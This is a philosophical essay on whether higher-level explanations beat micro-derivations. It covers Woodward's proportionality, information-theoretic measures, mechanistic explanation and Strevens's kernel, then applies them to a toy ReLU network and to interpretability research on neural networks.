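3. Once the macro variables have particular values, no intervention on the micro variables that is compatible with those values would change the effect.

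The pigeon example meets all of these requirements. Changing the target from red to blue changes the pigeon's behaviour, and so does changing it from scarlet to navy. But if the target stays red, changing its shade makes no difference. Likewise, given the peg's size, shape and rigidity, its particles are irrelevant.

Conditional irrelevance requires more than multiple realizability, because a macro state can be multiply realizable even when the differences between its micro states affect the outcome. In Sober's example, smoking is multiply realizable, but the two carcinogens carry different risks, so the difference between them is still relevant given that someone smokes.

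Woodward thinks that perfect irrelevance may be uncommon and that near irrelevance is often enough. For a gas at a given temperature, volume and pressure, all but very rare arrangements of the molecules lead to the same large-scale behaviour. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff observed that if nature didn't work like this, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks.

Woodward claims that a macro account would be no worse than a micro-derivation that someone had actually produced, not that it would be better. He also claims that only explanations people can produce are worth comparing. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity. He had helped to create the theory of how electrons behave, and an explanation must follow from it somehow, but he did not have that explanation.

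According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, this amounts to giving up on showing that higher-level explanations are objectively better. Fundamental physics would satisfy the new condition best, and Woodward answers that its explanations are never available in practice. That answer is reasonable for gases and stock markets, but it helps less with a neural network, where the detailed calculation is available.

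### Proportionality in bits

In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) set practical limits aside and ask whether proportionality can show that higher-level causes are autonomous, meaning that they have some influence or explanatory value that their lower-level realizers lack. They use information theory to measure proportionality and answer this question.

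The basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all the possible values of Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The mutual information between X and Y is how much of the uncertainty about Y disappears when one learns X:

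I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Finally, H(Y, X) is the uncertainty about X and Y together. Gebharter and Eronen calculate all this for interventions on X, so that a common cause of X and Y doesn't make X seem more influential than it is. They then define three measures, each between 0 and 1:

PROP = I(Y; X) / H(Y, X)  
SPEC_c = I(Y; X) / H(Y)  
SPEC_e = I(Y; X) / H(X)

PROP measures proportionality. It is 1 when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa, as Woodward's two original clauses require. SPEC_c, the specificity of the cause for the effect, is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that knowing the cause removes. Gebharter and Eronen also treat it as a measure of how much control the cause gives over the effect. SPEC_e, the specificity of the effect for the cause, is the share of the uncertainty about the cause that knowing the effect removes.

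Suppose an experimenter picks one of four equally likely shades: scarlet, crimson, navy and azure. The pigeon always pecks at the two reds and never at the two blues, so it pecks half the time, and the uncertainty about pecking is 1 bit. The uncertainty about colour is also 1 bit, because red and blue are equally likely, and the uncertainty about shade is 2 bits. Colour and shade each determine whether the pigeon pecks, so learning either removes the whole bit of uncertainty about pecking. For the same reason, the uncertainty about either cause and the pecking together equals the uncertainty about that cause alone.

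| | Exact shade | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the cause, H(X) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty about cause and effect together, H(Y, X) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about pecking, I(Y; X) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| PROP | 0.5 | 1 |
| SPEC_c | 1 | 1 |
| SPEC_e | 0.5 | 1 |

Colour is twice as proportional as shade, but both carry 1 bit of information about pecking. With 1,024 equally likely shades, half of them red, the uncertainty about the shade would be 10 bits and the PROP of shade would fall to 0.1, but shade would still carry 1 bit about pecking.

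The scores also depend on the effect being explained. If the pigeon moved its head in four different ways, one for each shade, the uncertainty about its movement would be 2 bits. Shade would then have a PROP of 1 and colour only 0.5, and knowing the colour would remove only half of the uncertainty. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that whether the higher-level or the lower-level cause is more proportional is an empirical question.

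Unlike its proportionality, the specificity (SPEC_c) of a higher-level cause can never exceed that of its realizers, though it can equal it. Someone who knows the shade also knows the colour, and in Gebharter and Eronen's model the colour can affect the pigeon only through the shade, so colour can't carry more information about any effect than shade does. They argue that SPEC_c, and not PROP, measures how well a cause answers questions about what would have happened otherwise. They conclude that proportionality does not establish the autonomy of higher-level explanation, because a cause can be more proportional than its realizers without answering any question that the realizers leave open.

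Knowing the more proportional cause can even answer fewer questions about the effect. One of their numerical examples fits a less reliable pigeon, which pecks at scarlet 50% of the time, at crimson 80% of the time, and at each of the blues 20% of the time. Colour is the more proportional cause, with a PROP of about 0.085 against 0.069 for shade. But knowing the colour removes only about 16% of the uncertainty about pecking, while knowing the shade removes about 20%. Anyone who chose colour because it is more proportional would miss that this pigeon pecks at crimson much more often than at scarlet.

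Gebharter and Eronen accept a weaker kind of autonomy, Woodward's conditional irrelevance expressed in bits. It holds if colour carries some information about pecking and shade adds none once the colour is known. They doubt that this is common outside simple examples. If a mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.7 when one neural state realizes it and 0.69 when another does, the neural details are relevant. But if the two neural states are equally common, ignoring the difference loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the second mental state. Cases like this fall short of perfect irrelevance, but they are hardly a problem for Woodward, who thinks near irrelevance is enough.

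### Equal information and equal explanation

A defender of the macro account therefore has to concede that, for a particular effect and a fixed set of cases, the macro account never contains information about the effect that a complete micro account lacks. But she can still deny that two accounts with the same information explain the effect equally well.

Suppose that the experimenter tosses a fair coin before showing each target, and that someone explains the pecking by the target's colour together with the result of the toss. This combined cause has four equally likely values, and it carries the same 1 bit about pecking as colour alone. Its SPEC_c is 1. Judged by SPEC_c alone, the explanation is as good as before, although the toss is as irrelevant to the pecking as the spell was to the dissolving salt. PROP, however, drops from 1 to 0.5. So the defender has a reason to care about proportionality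 as well as information. Gebharter and Eronen leave room for this, because they say that explanatory power may involve more than answering questions about what would have happened otherwise.

However, the colour with the coin toss gets the same scores as the exact shade, even though the toss never makes a difference to the pigeon and changing the shade from scarlet to navy does. PROP does not distinguish irrelevant detail from excessive detail, so a low score doesn't show that an account fails to explain. Some irrelevant detail doesn't affect the score at all. The survey's example is "the presentation of a red target together with the existence of black holes", since black holes exist whichever target the pigeon sees.

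The defender has a better argument from cases outside the original set. Anyone who knows that the pigeon pecks at red can predict that it will peck at a ruby target the first time it sees one. A list of its responses to scarlet, crimson, navy and azure has no entry for ruby. One could add the entry by testing the pigeon or by reasoning that ruby is a shade of red, but that reasoning uses the macro account. The measures don't reflect this advantage because they apply to a fixed set of shades with fixed probabilities.

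A reductionist can reply that a full account of the pigeon's eyes and brain would also predict the response to ruby. That is true, and such an account describes what happens between the target and the peck, not just the target in finer detail. Franklin-Hall thinks interventionists must always rank such accounts higher. Someone who knows how a car's engine works can answer every question that someone who knows only about the accelerator pedal can, and can also say what would happen if part of the engine failed. Similarly, an account of the pigeon's eyes and brain could show what the pigeon would do with a damaged retina. But that answers a further question, and it seems to add little to the explanation of why a healthy pigeon pecks at both ruby and scarlet.

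## How mechanistic explanations select relevant detail

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's parts work together to produce something the system does. For the pigeon, it would describe how the eyes and brain turn a red target into a peck. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists, including William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden and Peter Machamer, have argued that biologists mostly explain things this way rather than by deducing them from laws. Like reductionists, mechanists look to a system's parts, but they leave most of the parts out, so they need a way to decide which ones belong in an explanation and how precisely to describe them.

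### Parts, activities and organization

Machamer, Darden and Craver defined mechanisms in 2000 as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen wrote instead of parts, operations and organization. But Franklin-Hall finds in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that such definitions differ more in language than in content.

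The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when someone touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich describe the mechanism in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, and a network of other neurons passes it to motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. The description names parts (neurons and muscles), activities (firing and contracting) and organization (which part acts on which, and in what order). It leaves out the worm's gut and the positions of nearly all its atoms.

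A complete micro-description of the worm would include all of that, whatever anyone wanted to explain, but a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. Craver and his co-authors say that there is no mechanism of the worm, only mechanisms for the things it does, and the mechanism for laying eggs would include different parts. Levels also depend on the phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), one thing is at a lower level than another if it is one of the other's working parts, so things of very different sizes can be at the same level.

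### Craver's test of relevance

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a component of a mechanism. It is a component if it meets three conditions:

1. It is part of the system.
2. Some intervention on what the part does changes the behaviour of the whole.
3. Some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does.

An experimenter might check the second condition by destroying a touch-sensitive neuron and seeing whether the worm still backs up. She might check the third by tapping the worm's head and recording whether the neuron fires. Meeting all three conditions is enough to make something a component, but Craver did not claim that every component meets them. He counted a part as irrelevant if it fails both the second and the third. If it fails only one, the test is inconclusive. For example, damaging the gut might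 eventually leave the worm too weak to back up, but tapping the worm's head does not change how it digests food.

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that the third condition makes no sense. An intervention on a cause may change the effect only through that cause. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reaction, so nobody can change the whole reaction first and then see what this does to the firing. Craver and colleagues agree that a whole can't act on its own parts. They keep the experiments but describe them as interventions at different stages of a process that begins with the tap and ends with the worm backing up:

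- Tap the head, and check that the neuron fires and the worm backs up.
- Block the neuron and tap the head, and check that the worm no longer backs up normally.
- Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and check that the worm backs up.

The results must also match, so the neuron has to do the same kind of thing, to a similar degree, in each experiment. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never makes it fire that hard, so the neuron's death is not evidence about the mechanism for backing up. If the experiments succeed and match, the firing lies causally between the touch and the reversal, which makes it part of the mechanism according to Craver and his co-authors. The revision did not satisfy the critics, but it removes the idea of a whole acting on its parts.

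The test would exclude the colour of Putnam's peg, but it is less useful for ruling out excessive precision. For example, it can show that a neuron's firing matters, but not whether an explanation should give the firing rate to twelve decimal places.

### Strevens's procedure

Michael Strevens's procedure, from his book *Depth* (2008), does deal with excessive precision. It starts with all the detail and then removes what the outcome did not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a broken window, but it can also be applied to the peg:

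1. **Start with a full causal derivation.** The premises must be true, and the derivation must follow the causes that produced the outcome. Here the premises are the laws of physics and the state of every particle in the peg, the board and the hand that pushes, and the outcome is that the peg stops at the round hole.
2. **Remove premises that the derivation does not need.** The moon's pull on the peg goes, and so do the particles of green paint.
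3. **Make the remaining premises less specific as long as they still entail the outcome.** Exact positions can give way to "the particles form a cube 15/16 of an inch on each side, with bonds too strong for the push to bend or break". That can give way to "the peg is a rigid cube more than 0.71 inches on each side".
4. **Stop when nothing weaker would do.** "The peg is a rigid cube" no longer entails the outcome, because a small enough cube would go through.

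Whatever remains made a difference to the outcome. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth* gives Strevens's name for the result, an "explanatory kernel".

The third step also works for the glass of melting ice, where nobody could shorten the list of molecules by deleting lines. Strevens can replace the whole list with a weaker statement that follows from it, for example that the ice weighs as much as the water it displaces.

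How much detail an explanation needs depends on the outcome it explains. An explanation of why a window shattered can leave out nearly everything about the rock's exact shape and path, but explaining the exact pattern of the broken glass requires much more of that detail.

On this view, Putnam was right that the micro-derivation, with its list of particles, is not yet the best explanation of why the peg stops, but the better macro explanation must be obtainable from it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Strevens, the procedure describes how a macro explanation must be related to physics if it is to explain anything. Nobody needs to carry out the procedure to find a good explanation.

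Franklin-Hall counts this among the accounts on which some high-level explanations are objectively better than low-level ones, a view Sober rejected. Sober could reply that the kernel follows from the full derivation, so a reader who has the derivation lacks nothing. But the hexed salt shows that an explanation can be worse because of what it includes, even when nothing is missing. The peg's exact particle positions, beyond what its size, shape and rigidity require, made no more difference than the spell did. Sober could still value the extra detail for other reasons, such as showing what makes wood in particular rigid.

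### Cohesion

Without a further rule, the third step would weaken the explanation too much. "A rock hit the window or a sonic boom reached it" is weaker than "a rock hit the window", but with suitable details about the rock and the boom, it still entails that the window broke. One could keep adding alternatives until the explanation listed everything that could have broken the window. This is the same problem as Franklin-Hall's long list of reasons the pigeon might have pecked.

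Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means that the different ways a premise could be true must be "causally contiguous". Roughly, the processes must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. Throwing a slightly heavier rock slightly faster is close to the original throw, but a sonic boom is not. The procedure looks for the most general description that is still cohesive and accurate. Cohesion rules out the long list without appealing to what people find interesting or can control, but it depends on a measure of closeness between physical processes, which is much harder to state than the idea of cohesion.

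It also raises a problem for the peg example. Oak and brass are both rigid, but different kinds of bonds hold them together, and the continuous substance Putnam imagined has no molecules to bond. If the processes that make these materials rigid are not neighbouring ones, then "rigid" groups unrelated causes under one word, and the procedure should have stopped earlier, for example at a rigid wooden cube.

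Strevens's solution is to let an explanation take some facts for granted, as part of what he calls a framework. An answer to Putnam's question can put the peg's rigidity into the framework and cite only the shapes and sizes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens holds that filling in what a framework assumes should in principle make the explanation deeper. An explanation that included the oak peg's bonds would then be deeper than one that just called the peg rigid. Putnam would probably have disagreed, since he thought the more general explanation was better.

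### More detail and more relevant detail

Several philosophers have objected that mechanists are committed to the view that more detail always makes an explanation better. They often cite Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. The model gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but it did not specify which molecular changes open and close them. Craver called it a "mechanism sketch", a description with gaps that still need filling. Critics including Robert Batterman, Collin Rice, Arnon Levy, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross replied that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse.

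Craver and David Kaplan answered in 2020 that mechanists had never claimed otherwise. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an explanation of how something works must include some details of the mechanism but need not include them all. They use the term "Salmon completeness", after Wesley Salmon, for a description that contains all the relevant parts, activities and organization and nothing irrelevant. This standard measures how much of the mechanism a model covers, and a model that falls short of it can still explain. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's 2007 book as already asking for "all and only" the relevant components, which supports his claim that critics misread him.

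Mechanists also accept explanations that describe no mechanism. Smoking can explain why someone has lung cancer, and heating can explain why a gas expanded, without any account of what happened in between. They ask for a mechanism when the question is how the cause leads to the effect. A formula that only gives the output for each input doesn't answer that question, however accurate it is.

Craver and Kaplan claim that more relevant detail is better, so they don't have to defend the view that more detail is always better. But their claim is only as clear as their notion of relevance. The molecules that make up an ion channel affect whether it opens, and the atoms affect what the molecules do. If everything that affects the outcome is relevant, a complete description of the mechanism for the action potential would come close to a micro-derivation. To prevent this, mechanists seem to need either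 Woodward's conditional irrelevance or something like Strevens's procedure. For instance, once we know that a channel is open, the exact positions of its atoms may be conditionally irrelevant.

### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have labelled the important distinctions without explaining how to draw them. Her example is a neuron that receives chemical signals, called neurotransmitters, at one end and then releases its own at the other. In the textbook account, the arriving molecules attach to channels and open them, and sodium ions rush into the cell. The resulting change in voltage opens more channels further along, sending a pulse down the cell. When the pulse reaches the far end, calcium enters, and small sacs release neurotransmitters outside the cell.

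She sets three other accounts beside it, each of which describes organized parts that change in regular ways:

- One replaces an early step with a slight vibration of the membrane, which always occurs when the molecules attach but has no effect on anything later.
- Another divides the neuron into four equal chunks and says that the first changes the second, the second the third, and the third the fourth, which releases the neurotransmitters.
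- The last describes the whole process atom by atom.

All three seem worse than the textbook account, and Franklin-Hall asks what principle rules them out. The vibration is the easiest to exclude, because preventing it would not prevent the release. Mechanists can use Woodward's account of causation here, as Craver did, but Franklin-Hall points out that the answer then comes from Woodward.

The quarter-neurons are harder to rule out because they pass Craver's original test. Damaging one can stop the release, and stimulating the neuron changes what each of them does. They should also pass the revised test, because the change in each quarter lies causally between the input and the output. Craver suggested that genuine components have stable properties, but a quarter-neuron can pass on the signal in all the conditions in which the whole neuron works. Demanding the most stable parts would be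 worse for mechanists, because proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and the search for greater stability would end with the particles of physics. One could instead accept whatever parts biologists use, but Franklin-Hall objects that this reports what scientists do without explaining why it is right.

A mechanist might answer that the account of the quarters is true but uninformative. It correctly implies that cutting the neuron in the middle would block the signal, but not that a drug that blocks sodium channels would. The textbook account implies both. This seems a good reason to prefer channels to quarters, but by the same standard the atomic account should be better still. Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem. Many mechanists think that an explanation should go down one level, to the immediate components, and that separate explanations should cover how those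 components work. But if looking inside the neuron improves the explanation, they have to say why looking inside the channels would not improve it further. A reductionist can say that scientists stop at the channels only because people can't follow more, much as Rosenberg said about cells.

Conditional irrelevance justifies mechanists in stopping at the channels but, as Woodward's own version shows, gives no reason to think that including the atoms would make the explanation worse. Strevens's procedure does give such a reason. It is less helpful with the quarter-neurons, because a statement about quarters can be true, causal and quite unspecific, and the ordinary neurons that make it true may well be similar enough to count as cohesive. Choosing the parts therefore seems harder than deciding how much detail to give about them.

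### The peg and the chromosomes as mechanisms

Putnam and Kitcher argued against explanations that describe every particle or molecule. Putnam's objection doesn't apply to a mechanistic explanation of why the peg stops, because that explanation would include only the peg's corners, the edge of the hole and the bonds that keep the corners apart.

Part of the explanation is still not mechanistic, because it relies on geometry, and mathematical truths are not mechanisms. The geometry explains why the corners would have to give way for the peg to fit through the hole, and the bonds explain why they don't. Putnam was right that the geometry is indispensable, but a mechanist can agree with that.

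Kitcher's preferred explanation of Mendel's second law is mechanistic. Its parts are chromosomes and a spindle, its activities are pairing and separating, and its organization is the way the pairs line up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that an explanation sometimes has to move to larger things, here from genes to the chromosomes that carry them. So Kitcher and the reductionists agree that inheritance should be explained by its parts. They disagree about whether to continue from the chromosomes to their molecules, which is another instance of the stop problem.

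Mechanists can partly answer it by pointing out that the molecules often belong to the mechanism for a different phenomenon. In *Mechanisms in Molecular Biology*, Baetu says that classical genetics is mainly about how organisms transmit traits, while molecular biology grew out of the question of how genes produce them. For instance, the fibres in sickle-cell anaemia are part of the mechanism for the disease, not the mechanism for its inheritance.

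But some molecules do help to separate the chromosomes, and for these Kitcher needs a further argument. He argued that meiosis belongs with every other process that separates pairs, including sorting gloves into drawers. Strevens's cohesion requirement counts against this category because the processes in it are physically too different. Applied to a molecular derivation of the law, Strevens's procedure would more probably stop at the chromosomes, stating that the members of each pair go to opposite poles and that the pairs line up without bias. Kitcher would then be right that the chromosomes explain the law better than a list of molecules does, though not because meiosis resembles sorting gloves. The uniform machinery that Waters cited against Kitcher would support this conclusion, because it makes the ways real cells separate their chromosomes similar enough for one explanation to cover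 them.

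## Computing a network's output and explaining it

A network's forward pass is a derivation that a computer actually carries out, unlike the ones Putnam and Kitcher argued about. If the network is small enough, a person can also do it by hand and compare it with coarser accounts.

### A network that returns a distance

Take a network that receives two numbers, a and b, and calculates

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

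ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the common rule that turns negative sums into zero. The network has two units between its input and its output. One multiplies a by 1 and b by −1, the other multiplies a by −1 and b by 1, and the output adds their activations. If a is 5 and b is 3, the forward pass is

first unit: 1 × 5 + (−1) × 3 = 2, which ReLU leaves at 2  
second unit: (−1) × 5 + 1 × 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0  
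output: 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2

This is a complete micro-derivation. Its premises are the input, the weights and the rules for the units, which together determine the output. For a network of any size, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the record of every step in its computation the "straightforward explanation" of an output, and note that it formally proves that the network gives this output for this input. But they think it is usually a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

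The derivation covers only the network's own output, which for a language model is a list of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Other software then picks one, often at random, and runs the network again. Deriving a chatbot's whole answer would therefore require many forward passes and a record of every random choice. The derivation can leave out the computer's transistors because any chip that does the arithmetic correctly gives the same output.

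Two coarser accounts are also true of the distance network. On the middle account, one unit outputs the size of the difference when a is larger, the other does so when b is larger, and each outputs zero otherwise, so their sum is always the size of the difference. On the coarsest account, the network returns the distance between two numbers. This account immediately gives the output for 105 and 103, which the arithmetic for 5 and 3 does not.

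Now double the weights into both units and halve the weights out of them:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first unit | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Weights into the second unit | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Activations for 5 and 3 | 2, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Weights into the output | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Output | 2 | 2 |

The two networks agree on every input, because doubling a sum before applying ReLU doubles the result. Any positive number would work in place of 2, so the distance network has infinitely many realizers. Doubling only the incoming weights would have raised the output to 4, but their size makes no difference as long as the outgoing weights compensate. This is an example of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

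The middle account is a small mechanistic account, since it gives the network's parts, what they do and how they combine. It is coarser than the weights, and so it is true of every rescaled network. It is also finer than the behaviour, as a rival network with a different mechanism shows:

y = 2 × ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

For 5 and 3 this gives 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, and for 3 and 5 it gives 0 − 3 + 5 = 2. The rival network returns the distance whenever neither number is negative, but it has no unit dedicated to cases where b is larger.

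An argument against micro-derivations therefore doesn't automatically apply to mechanistic accounts. Putnam could object that the exact weights obscure what matters, but an explanation of how the network finds the distance has to include what each of the two units does.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed sorting accounts of this kind into three levels. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level concerns how something physical carries them out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) illustrate the levels with birds in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The aerodynamics of flight belongs to the computational level, the flapping and soaring patterns of different species to the algorithmic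 level, and muscles, bones and feathers to the implementation level.

Marr's own example of the computational level was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the cashier enters the items in, and addition has that property. Similarly, the distance between 3 and 5 should be the same as the distance between 5 and 3. For language models, Ku and colleagues start from the task the models are trained to do, predicting the next piece of text. This task gives reason to expect that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if how common it is should not matter. GPT-4, for example, correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29.

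Researchers disagree about which level of explanation mechanistic work on networks belongs to. Ku and colleagues put the work and its main tools at the implementation level. These tools include activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, and sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put mechanistic explanations at the algorithmic level. They take the implementation level to be the multiplication of weights and the hardware that performs it, and say researchers already know essentially everything about both. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also places interpretability at the algorithmic level, as the study of representations and algorithms.

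The middle account of the distance network could belong to either Marr's algorithmic level or his implementation level. "Take the positive part of each difference and add them" is an algorithm, while "this unit computes a − b" describes how the network implements it. Ku and colleagues concede that the two levels are hard to separate in neural networks. The label matters less than how much an account leaves out. Marr's scheme also doesn't rank the levels, so it doesn't determine whether the micro-derivation is a worse explanation than the other accounts.

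The levels help distinguish claims of different strength. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a model may match people at the computational level by solving the same task, yet use different representations or search strategies. The distance network and its rival likewise solve the same task in different ways on non-negative numbers.

### Complete access and understanding

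Lillicrap and Kording asked in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) why people who know every weight and operation in a network still don't grasp how it works. A programmer can define, in under 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, what it has learned is spread over millions of weights. They held that people can understand only what they can describe compactly, and that nobody has an intermediate language for compactly describing what the weights do.

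Physicists have such a language for gases, which they describe by temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording thought that networks differ from gases in this respect, and their remarks about weights suggest why. Swapping the velocities of two molecules of the same gas doesn't change its temperature, but swapping two weights in a trained network may damage its ability to recognize dogs.

They recommended studying the rules by which a network learns, which are short enough to understand. This is good advice if the aim is to explain why networks trained on photographs come to recognise dogs. But the same rules applied to other photographs produce a different network, so the rules alone can't explain why this one mistook a husky for a wolf. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the theory of training and mechanistic research as complementary studies of the same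 system at different levels of abstraction. Mechanistic research has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and a theory of training could explain why those mechanisms form.

Sober could accept everything Lillicrap and Kording say about understanding, since a forward pass that no person can grasp may still explain the output. Compactness is also not enough for an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who tie understanding closely to compression, point out that a zip file need not help anyone understand the original. A zip file of a network's weights is shorter than the weights but no more illuminating. The middle account adds a description of how the outputs for different inputs depend on the same two units.

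Whether large networks have compact explanations of this kind is an empirical question, and some artificial examples are encouraging. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify its state at any moment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler by measures such as the length of its shortest description, as if it had replaced memorized examples with a rule. But for language models, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the abilities that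 interest people most.

### What makes an account mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions on a mechanistic explanation of a network. It must be about the model and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the model, trace the causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could be false. The middle account of the distance network meets all four. The full forward pass seems to meet them too, since it is about the model, mentions only real weights and activations, skips no step and would be false if any number in it were wrong. The conditions therefore exclude a mere correlation between inputs and outputs but not the micro-derivation.

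Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be faithful to the network's inner workings. They define an account as faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations. This definition rules out the middle account as a description of the rival network, even where the outputs agree. Read literally, though, it is too strict. The middle account gives 2 and 0 for the inputs 5 and 3, while the rescaled network has activations of 4 and 0. The account describes the rescaled network as well as it describes the original, so the definition needs a rule for translating the network's activations into the account's values, which here means dividing by two.

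They also see limits to low-level accounts. An explanation in terms of small components may be difficult or even impossible to turn into a higher-level one, just as it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. They think this limit can be overcome. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

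### Choosing between explanations

Since the four conditions don't exclude the forward pass, something else has to make it worse than the middle account. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for it among the "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include accuracy, simplicity, success with new data and the use of general laws. Another is co-explanation, which measures how much an explanation E connects separate observations x₁, x₂ and so on:

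co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

This seems to be what a list of separate forward passes lacks, but the formula doesn't capture it. If the network returns the distance, every output is certain given its input, so all the probabilities are 1 and the score is 0, the same as for the list. A vaguer account scores higher. Suppose someone knows only that the network returns either the distance every time or twice the distance every time, with equal probability. The outputs 2 for (5, 3) and 5 for (9, 4) then each have a probability of 1/2, and their joint probability is also 1/2, so the score is 1 bit. The difference between the list and the distance account has to come from simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank among the most important virtues, though they admit that researchers haven't settled how to measure it.

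They find the most promise in a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. The proof should guarantee as much accuracy as possible with as little computation as possible. One can always run the network on every input, which gives a perfect guarantee at the greatest cost. For the distance network and whole numbers from 0 to 999, that takes a million forward passes. The middle account reduces the proof to two cases:

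- If a is at least as large as b, the units give a − b and 0.
- If b is larger, they give 0 and b − a.

The sum is the distance in both cases. A million forward passes establish the same regularity as these two lines, but a reader who had only the passes could still ask why none of them went wrong. The amount of computation the two lines save also doesn't depend on anyone's tastes or memory. This supports Putnam's side on regularities, but so far only in small networks, because nobody knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger ones.

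### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Studying behaviour shows researchers what there is to explain and helps them choose between possible mechanisms. Researchers often present mechanistic research as an alternative to studying behaviour, a contrast that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call "at best, misleading" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Edge cases and patterns of failure can be especially informative because different algorithms may fail on different inputs. The distance network and its rival agree on all non-negative numbers, but researchers can tell them apart without looking inside by testing −5 and −3, for which the distance network returns 2 and the rival returns 0.

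However, the tester has to think of trying negative numbers, and the equations make it obvious that she should. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to purely behavioural explanations on similar grounds. There are too many possible inputs to check, so such an explanation must leave many out or lump them together, which makes it unreliable for inputs unlike those already tried. This is a reason to combine the two kinds of evidence, as Williams and colleagues also recommend.

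Williams and colleagues also doubt that each network has one true decomposition into parts. A sparse autoencoder may find one feature or split it into several narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, as a neuron's firing contains the opening of ion channels, and that different decompositions suit different purposes. They use the same idea to reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. Looking for mechanisms doesn't commit anyone to treating the lowest-level ones as the most important or the most real.

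Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They say it would be a miracle if an account correctly predicted the activations at every layer and the effects of changing them without being at least roughly right. That is a good reason to believe a successful account, but it doesn't show that only one account could succeed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features sparse autoencoders find are not the only way to decompose a model's activity, so the evidence doesn't settle which features are its mechanisms. Two decompositions can both be right if one is just finer than the other, but at least one is wrong if they make conflicting claims about what causes an output.

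### Putnam's premises

Putnam's argument began with the premise that someone could in principle deduce the peg's behaviour from its particles. People who have a network's weights can now do the equivalent in practice for a single output, though many companies keep their weights private. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts that are 20 pieces long. Deriving a regularity across all of them by computing a language model's response to each one is possible only in principle, like the deduction for the peg.

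The premise that an explanation has to bring out the features that matter also applies to neural networks, but it is much harder to satisfy. Everyone can see a peg's sides and corners, but a language model's weights have no labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the variables that matter in the model's computation to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover.

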